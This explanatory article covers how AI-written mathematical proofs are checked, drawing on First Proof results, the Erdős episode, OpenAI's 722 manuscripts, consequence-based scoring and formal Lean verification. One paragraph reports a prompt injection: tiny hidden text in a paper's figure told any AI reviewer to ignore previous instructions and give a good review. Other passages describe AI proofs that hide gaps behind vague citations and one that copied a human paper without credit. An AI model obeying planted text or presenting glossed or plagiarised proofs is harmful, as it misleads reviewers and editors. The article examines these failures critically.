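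The next task is to find the hardest step. The June referees often complained that AI systems wrote out routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the most difficult ones. One solution covered easy material at length, then had only a vague paragraph about standard arguments for the crucial step, citing important but irrelevant works. A sudden drop in detail is therefore a good place to start reading closely.

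Specialists are needed because the error at that step can be small. In a June problem about a random process, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly identified the key point but justified it by citing a known result that holds only *almost everywhere*, meaning it can fail on a set of measure zero. The proof needed the result to hold everywhere. The organisers noted that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

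Formalising comes last because it is slow, and the work is wasted if the result turns out to be already known or misstated. Formalising only the hard step takes less work, but people then have to check the rest.

### First Proof, February 2026

The February questions came from the research of ten members of an eleven-person team. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. The team tried about 20 candidate questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. It kept only those that the models could restate from a one-page description and for which they found no earlier answer unknown to the team. The team opted out of having its chats used for training, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30.

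The team published the questions with encrypted answers on 5 February and released the answers on 13 February. Anyone could take part. The team had tested Gemini 3 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro itself. OpenAI ran an unreleased model, and Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini 3 Deep Think. Start-ups and amateurs also sent in solutions.

Nobody graded the entries formally. Each question's author commented on the best answers from the team's own tests. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI gave its own view of its attempts after feedback from experts. Trinh, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026) tested Aletheia and counted a question as solved if most of the experts assessing the answer accepted it.

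| Question | Best answers in the organisers' tests | OpenAI's attempt, by its own account | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cited a rough sketch as a detailed proof | Not listed as likely correct | Not solved |
| 2 | Relied on a condition that never holds | Withdrawn as incorrect | Solved |
| 3 | Used a construction that the question ruled out | Not listed as likely correct | Not solved |
| 4 | Asserted the final part without details | Likely correct | Not solved |
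| 5 | Right result, but parts of the proof sketched or garbled | Likely correct | Solved |
| 6 | Gemini's ending was vague, and ChatGPT gave no answer | Likely correct | Not solved |
| 7 | Relied on a false lemma | Not listed as likely correct | Solved |
| 8 | Left a gap when joining local constructions | Not listed as likely correct | Solved, but experts disagreed |
| 9 | Correct | Likely correct | Solved |
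| 10 | Correct | Likely correct | Solved |

Some of these failures would have been hard to spot from the writing. Question 3 asked for a random process with a certain long-run distribution, and excluded processes that use the formula for that distribution. The models used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that works for any distribution because it uses the formula. In some attempts at Question 1, a model started from a false statement and reasoned correctly to a false conclusion.

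The false lemma in Question 7 linked a map's fixed points to its Lefschetz number. Shifting the real line by one unit leaves no point fixed, so the number should have been zero, but under the proof's definition it was −1. More generally, a known family of examples has all the properties that the AI proofs used but doesn't satisfy the conclusion, so any proof that uses only those properties must fail.

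Aletheia produced two answers to this question, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* classifies one as valid and the other invalid. The invalid answer contains two proofs. The first has a well-hidden fatal error, and the second depends on the first, so it provides no independent support for the result.

Mohammed Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap in the AI proof for Question 8 before he found it. The proof moved the surroundings of each corner and edge of a surface into a standard position, with no discussion of whether those choices were compatible. He eventually traced the error to a claim that the edges and corners have non-overlapping neighbourhoods. The proof could be repaired, but only with a lot of calculation.

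Even the correct answers raised doubts about novelty. Question 9 was a variant of a theorem that the question's author had published in 2024. The answer to Question 10 was better than that of Tammy Kolda, who had set the question, because it needed less computation. But when she searched for the answer's main idea, she found it in an earlier paper that the model hadn't cited.

The total number of questions solved is uncertain. OpenAI and Google's experts between them counted eight as solved or likely solved, while Harvard FAS puts the number at six or more. OpenAI at first thought its answer to Question 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. It also admitted that its staff had suggested which strategies to retry, asked for clarifications after expert feedback, and sometimes picked the best of several attempts. According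 to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the rules didn't allow human mathematical input. Its reporter had the impression that most submissions were "very convincing nonsense".

### The same test with referees

For the June batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. Thirty specialists then refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. At least two specialists read each answer.

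An "essentially flawless" proof had only stylistic problems. The referees had a practical rule for separating minor from major revisions. An error was minor if the referee was so confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. They could not place a comprehensible and correct proof below minor revisions, however bad its citations were. These are the editors' decisions:

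| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, meaning they needed at most minor revisions. These covered seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil and Moonshot both use ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as their base model, so most of their cost came from extra attempts and checking. ProofCouncil passed one more problem than ChatGPT alone, for about 27 times the price. A technical fault kept ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6, which it would probably have solved. Momus runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its developers reported that timeouts had corrupted some of its runs.

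ProofCouncil also solved the random-process problem in a new way, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. But not every proof that passed was original. All three systems that solved Problem 2 adapted a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. One reused his terminology and labels, in places line by line, without citing him. The organisers said they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism.

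### Old proofs of "open" Erdős problems

In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems that nobody had solved, and had made progress on eleven others. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

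Weil's post was later deleted, and the researchers admitted the mistake. Checking the proofs more carefully would not have prevented it, because the mistake was claiming that they were new. A problem being listed as open is weak evidence that a proof of it is new, especially when one person maintains the list and the relevant papers use different terminology. The episode did show that GPT-5 was useful for searching the literature, which Terence Tao considered the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

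AI systems have since solved some Erdős problems for which nobody has reported an earlier proof. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, had used AI to solve one by February 2026. In May, OpenAI published a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the disproof to an unreleased model and says the result has already led to further work. A solution can also be new and correct but answer an easier question than Erdős meant to ask, as problem 124 showed. A count of "solved Erdős problems" is therefore hard to interpret unless it separates new proofs, rediscovered proofs and proofs of misstated problems.

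### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published only the results it judged significant. Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give the model's success rate, because of this selection and because a group can cover several problems.

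OpenAI acknowledged that some results had been checked more thoroughly than others, and that proofs without a formal version might contain errors. About 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. A panel of mathematicians advised on how to release the papers but did not endorse their findings.

The first corrections came within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a round-up of research integrity news, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, wasn't surprised that one error had affected three papers and expected people to find more.

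Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, or 0.4%, but this is weak evidence of the true error rate because nobody could have read most of the papers in a day. Several results may also rest on the same lemma, in which case checking each paper's own argument while taking the lemma for granted will miss an error that affects all of them.

Some readers couldn't understand the solutions well enough to look for errors. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The author also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one high-profile result a serious hallucination. That is a reason to look at the result, but one chatbot's answer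 is poor evidence that a proof is wrong.

### How much refereeing there is to go round

Thirty referees met for two days to assess 39 solutions in the June batch, or about 1.5 days of expert time for each. At that rate, checking the 419 main results without a formal proof would take about 645 days. The real figure could be much higher, because the June solutions were at most 12 pages long and the organisers had already found willing specialists in each field.

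Much of that time goes into rejecting bad proofs. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites two mathematicians who solved a problem with ChatGPT's help and estimated that about 80% of its arguments were incorrect. Another author found that GPT-5 skipped details that sometimes took days to fill in. AI systems can produce such arguments far faster than people can review them, so whoever submits a proof should do the quick checks before asking a specialist to review it.

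Some reviewers already pass papers to language models, so a paper can include hidden instructions meant to sway the review. Retraction Watch describes a biomechanics paper with a figure that contained tiny text in the same colour as the graph, telling any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and give a good review. The publisher has retracted the paper. Anyone who uses a model to grade outside submissions should remove hidden text first.

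### Scoring a solution by what it helps to solve

Son and colleagues propose another way to decide which solutions deserve an expert's attention. Mathematicians sometimes judge an unproved claim by its consequences, and the team applies this idea to solutions. If a solution contains the right method, reading it should help a model to solve similar problems whose answers are known. The procedure has four steps:

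1. Choose a few *neighbour questions* that use the same idea as the original problem and have known answers.
2. Show a model the original problem and one candidate solution.
3. Ask it to answer the neighbour questions, many times each.
4. Score the candidate by the share of correct answers.

Suppose the model makes ten attempts at each of two neighbour questions. After reading solution A, it gets 7 attempts right on the first question and 5 on the second, so A scores 12/20, or 0.6. After reading solution B, it gets 2 and 1 right, so B scores 3/20, or 0.15, and the method ranks A above B without checking any of the steps in either solution.

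One of the team's example problems asks for a number attached to an algebraic structure called D₈, and the correct answer is 11,504. One wrong solution starts well but then confuses two different counts and gets 170. A neighbour question asks for the same number for another structure, E₇. A correct solution to the D₈ problem shows a model what to count for E₇, but a model that has read the wrong solution may repeat the confusion.

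The team tested this on 70 research-level problems written by academics. Each came with the author's solution and nine AI-written ones, four correct and five incorrect, which people had checked. They used the same models both as ordinary graders and to answer the neighbour questions, with 64 runs for each method. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B:

| Measure | Ordinary grading | Scoring by consequences |
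|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked solution is correct | 67.2% | 76.3% |
| A correct solution ranks above an incorrect one | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| The author's solution scores above the average incorrect one | 48.6% | 82.9% |

About half the solutions were correct, so choosing at random would succeed about half the time on the first two measures. The advantage over ordinary grading was largest on problems the model could rarely solve. The team then examined 112 incorrect solutions that the grader had scored above average but that scored below average by their consequences. Of these, 80 skipped necessary steps and 77 contained faulty reasoning, with many doing both.

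The method fails when the neighbour questions are too easy or too hard. A bad solution gets a high score if the model can answer them without help, and a good one gets a low score if the model can't answer them even with it. On a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B ranked a correct solution first 93.5% of the time as an ordinary grader, but only 85.6% of the time when it scored solutions by their consequences.

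Good neighbour questions are also expensive, and the team paid authors about $600 for each problem, along with its neighbours and solutions. Questions made automatically from research papers or by Gemini 3 Pro also gave better results than ordinary grading, but the evidence is weaker because a model had labelled the solutions in that test. The team hasn't tested the method on unsolved problems.

A high score also doesn't show that a proof is valid. A solution with the right method and one unproved lemma could help the model answer neighbour questions as much as a complete proof. All the problems in the main test have short final answers, so the model can use a method without being able to justify it. Scoring by consequences is better suited to choosing which of several solutions an expert should read first than to verifying a proof.

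### Fluent writing and formal checking

Tao has argued that fluent writing is no longer a sign of sound mathematics. Writing a polished research paper used to require a good understanding of the field, so an editor could treat confident notation, sensible structure and relevant references as evidence that the argument was worth reading. A language model can produce all of these even when the argument fails.

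The June referees' reports support him. The referees called the writing in one rejected solution lucid and readable, although its crucial step was missing. But two correct solutions to Problem 6 were hard to check or "not well written", and the most poorly written answer to Problem 7 was also correct. Style can mislead model graders too. In Son and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B ranked the author's own solution above the average incorrect one less than half the time. The team suspects this is because experts write tersely, while models favour long, conventionally formatted answers.

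People who rely on formal checking reply that the quality of the prose doesn't matter if a computer has checked the proof. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a project in which Gemini wrote a proof and Claude turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. It concludes that Lean's kernel gives a "final guarantee of correctness" that neither model can offer alone. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark that includes open problems, counts a solution as correct only if the kernel accepts it without forbidden axioms.

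A formal proof checked by a kernel is convincing evidence that a result is correct, as long as the formal statement is faithful to the original claim and the kernel is sound. But many results have no formal proof, and the check doesn't show whether a theorem is new, important or copied from somebody else's paper. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* similarly argues that independent mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance.

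Formal systems have not removed the need for mathematicians in practice either. Aarhus University reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes its proofs in Lean, resolved 9 of 353 open problems from a famous collection. Gergely Bérczi, a mathematician at the university, identified suitable problems for the system, checked its solutions and helped write readable versions of the proofs.
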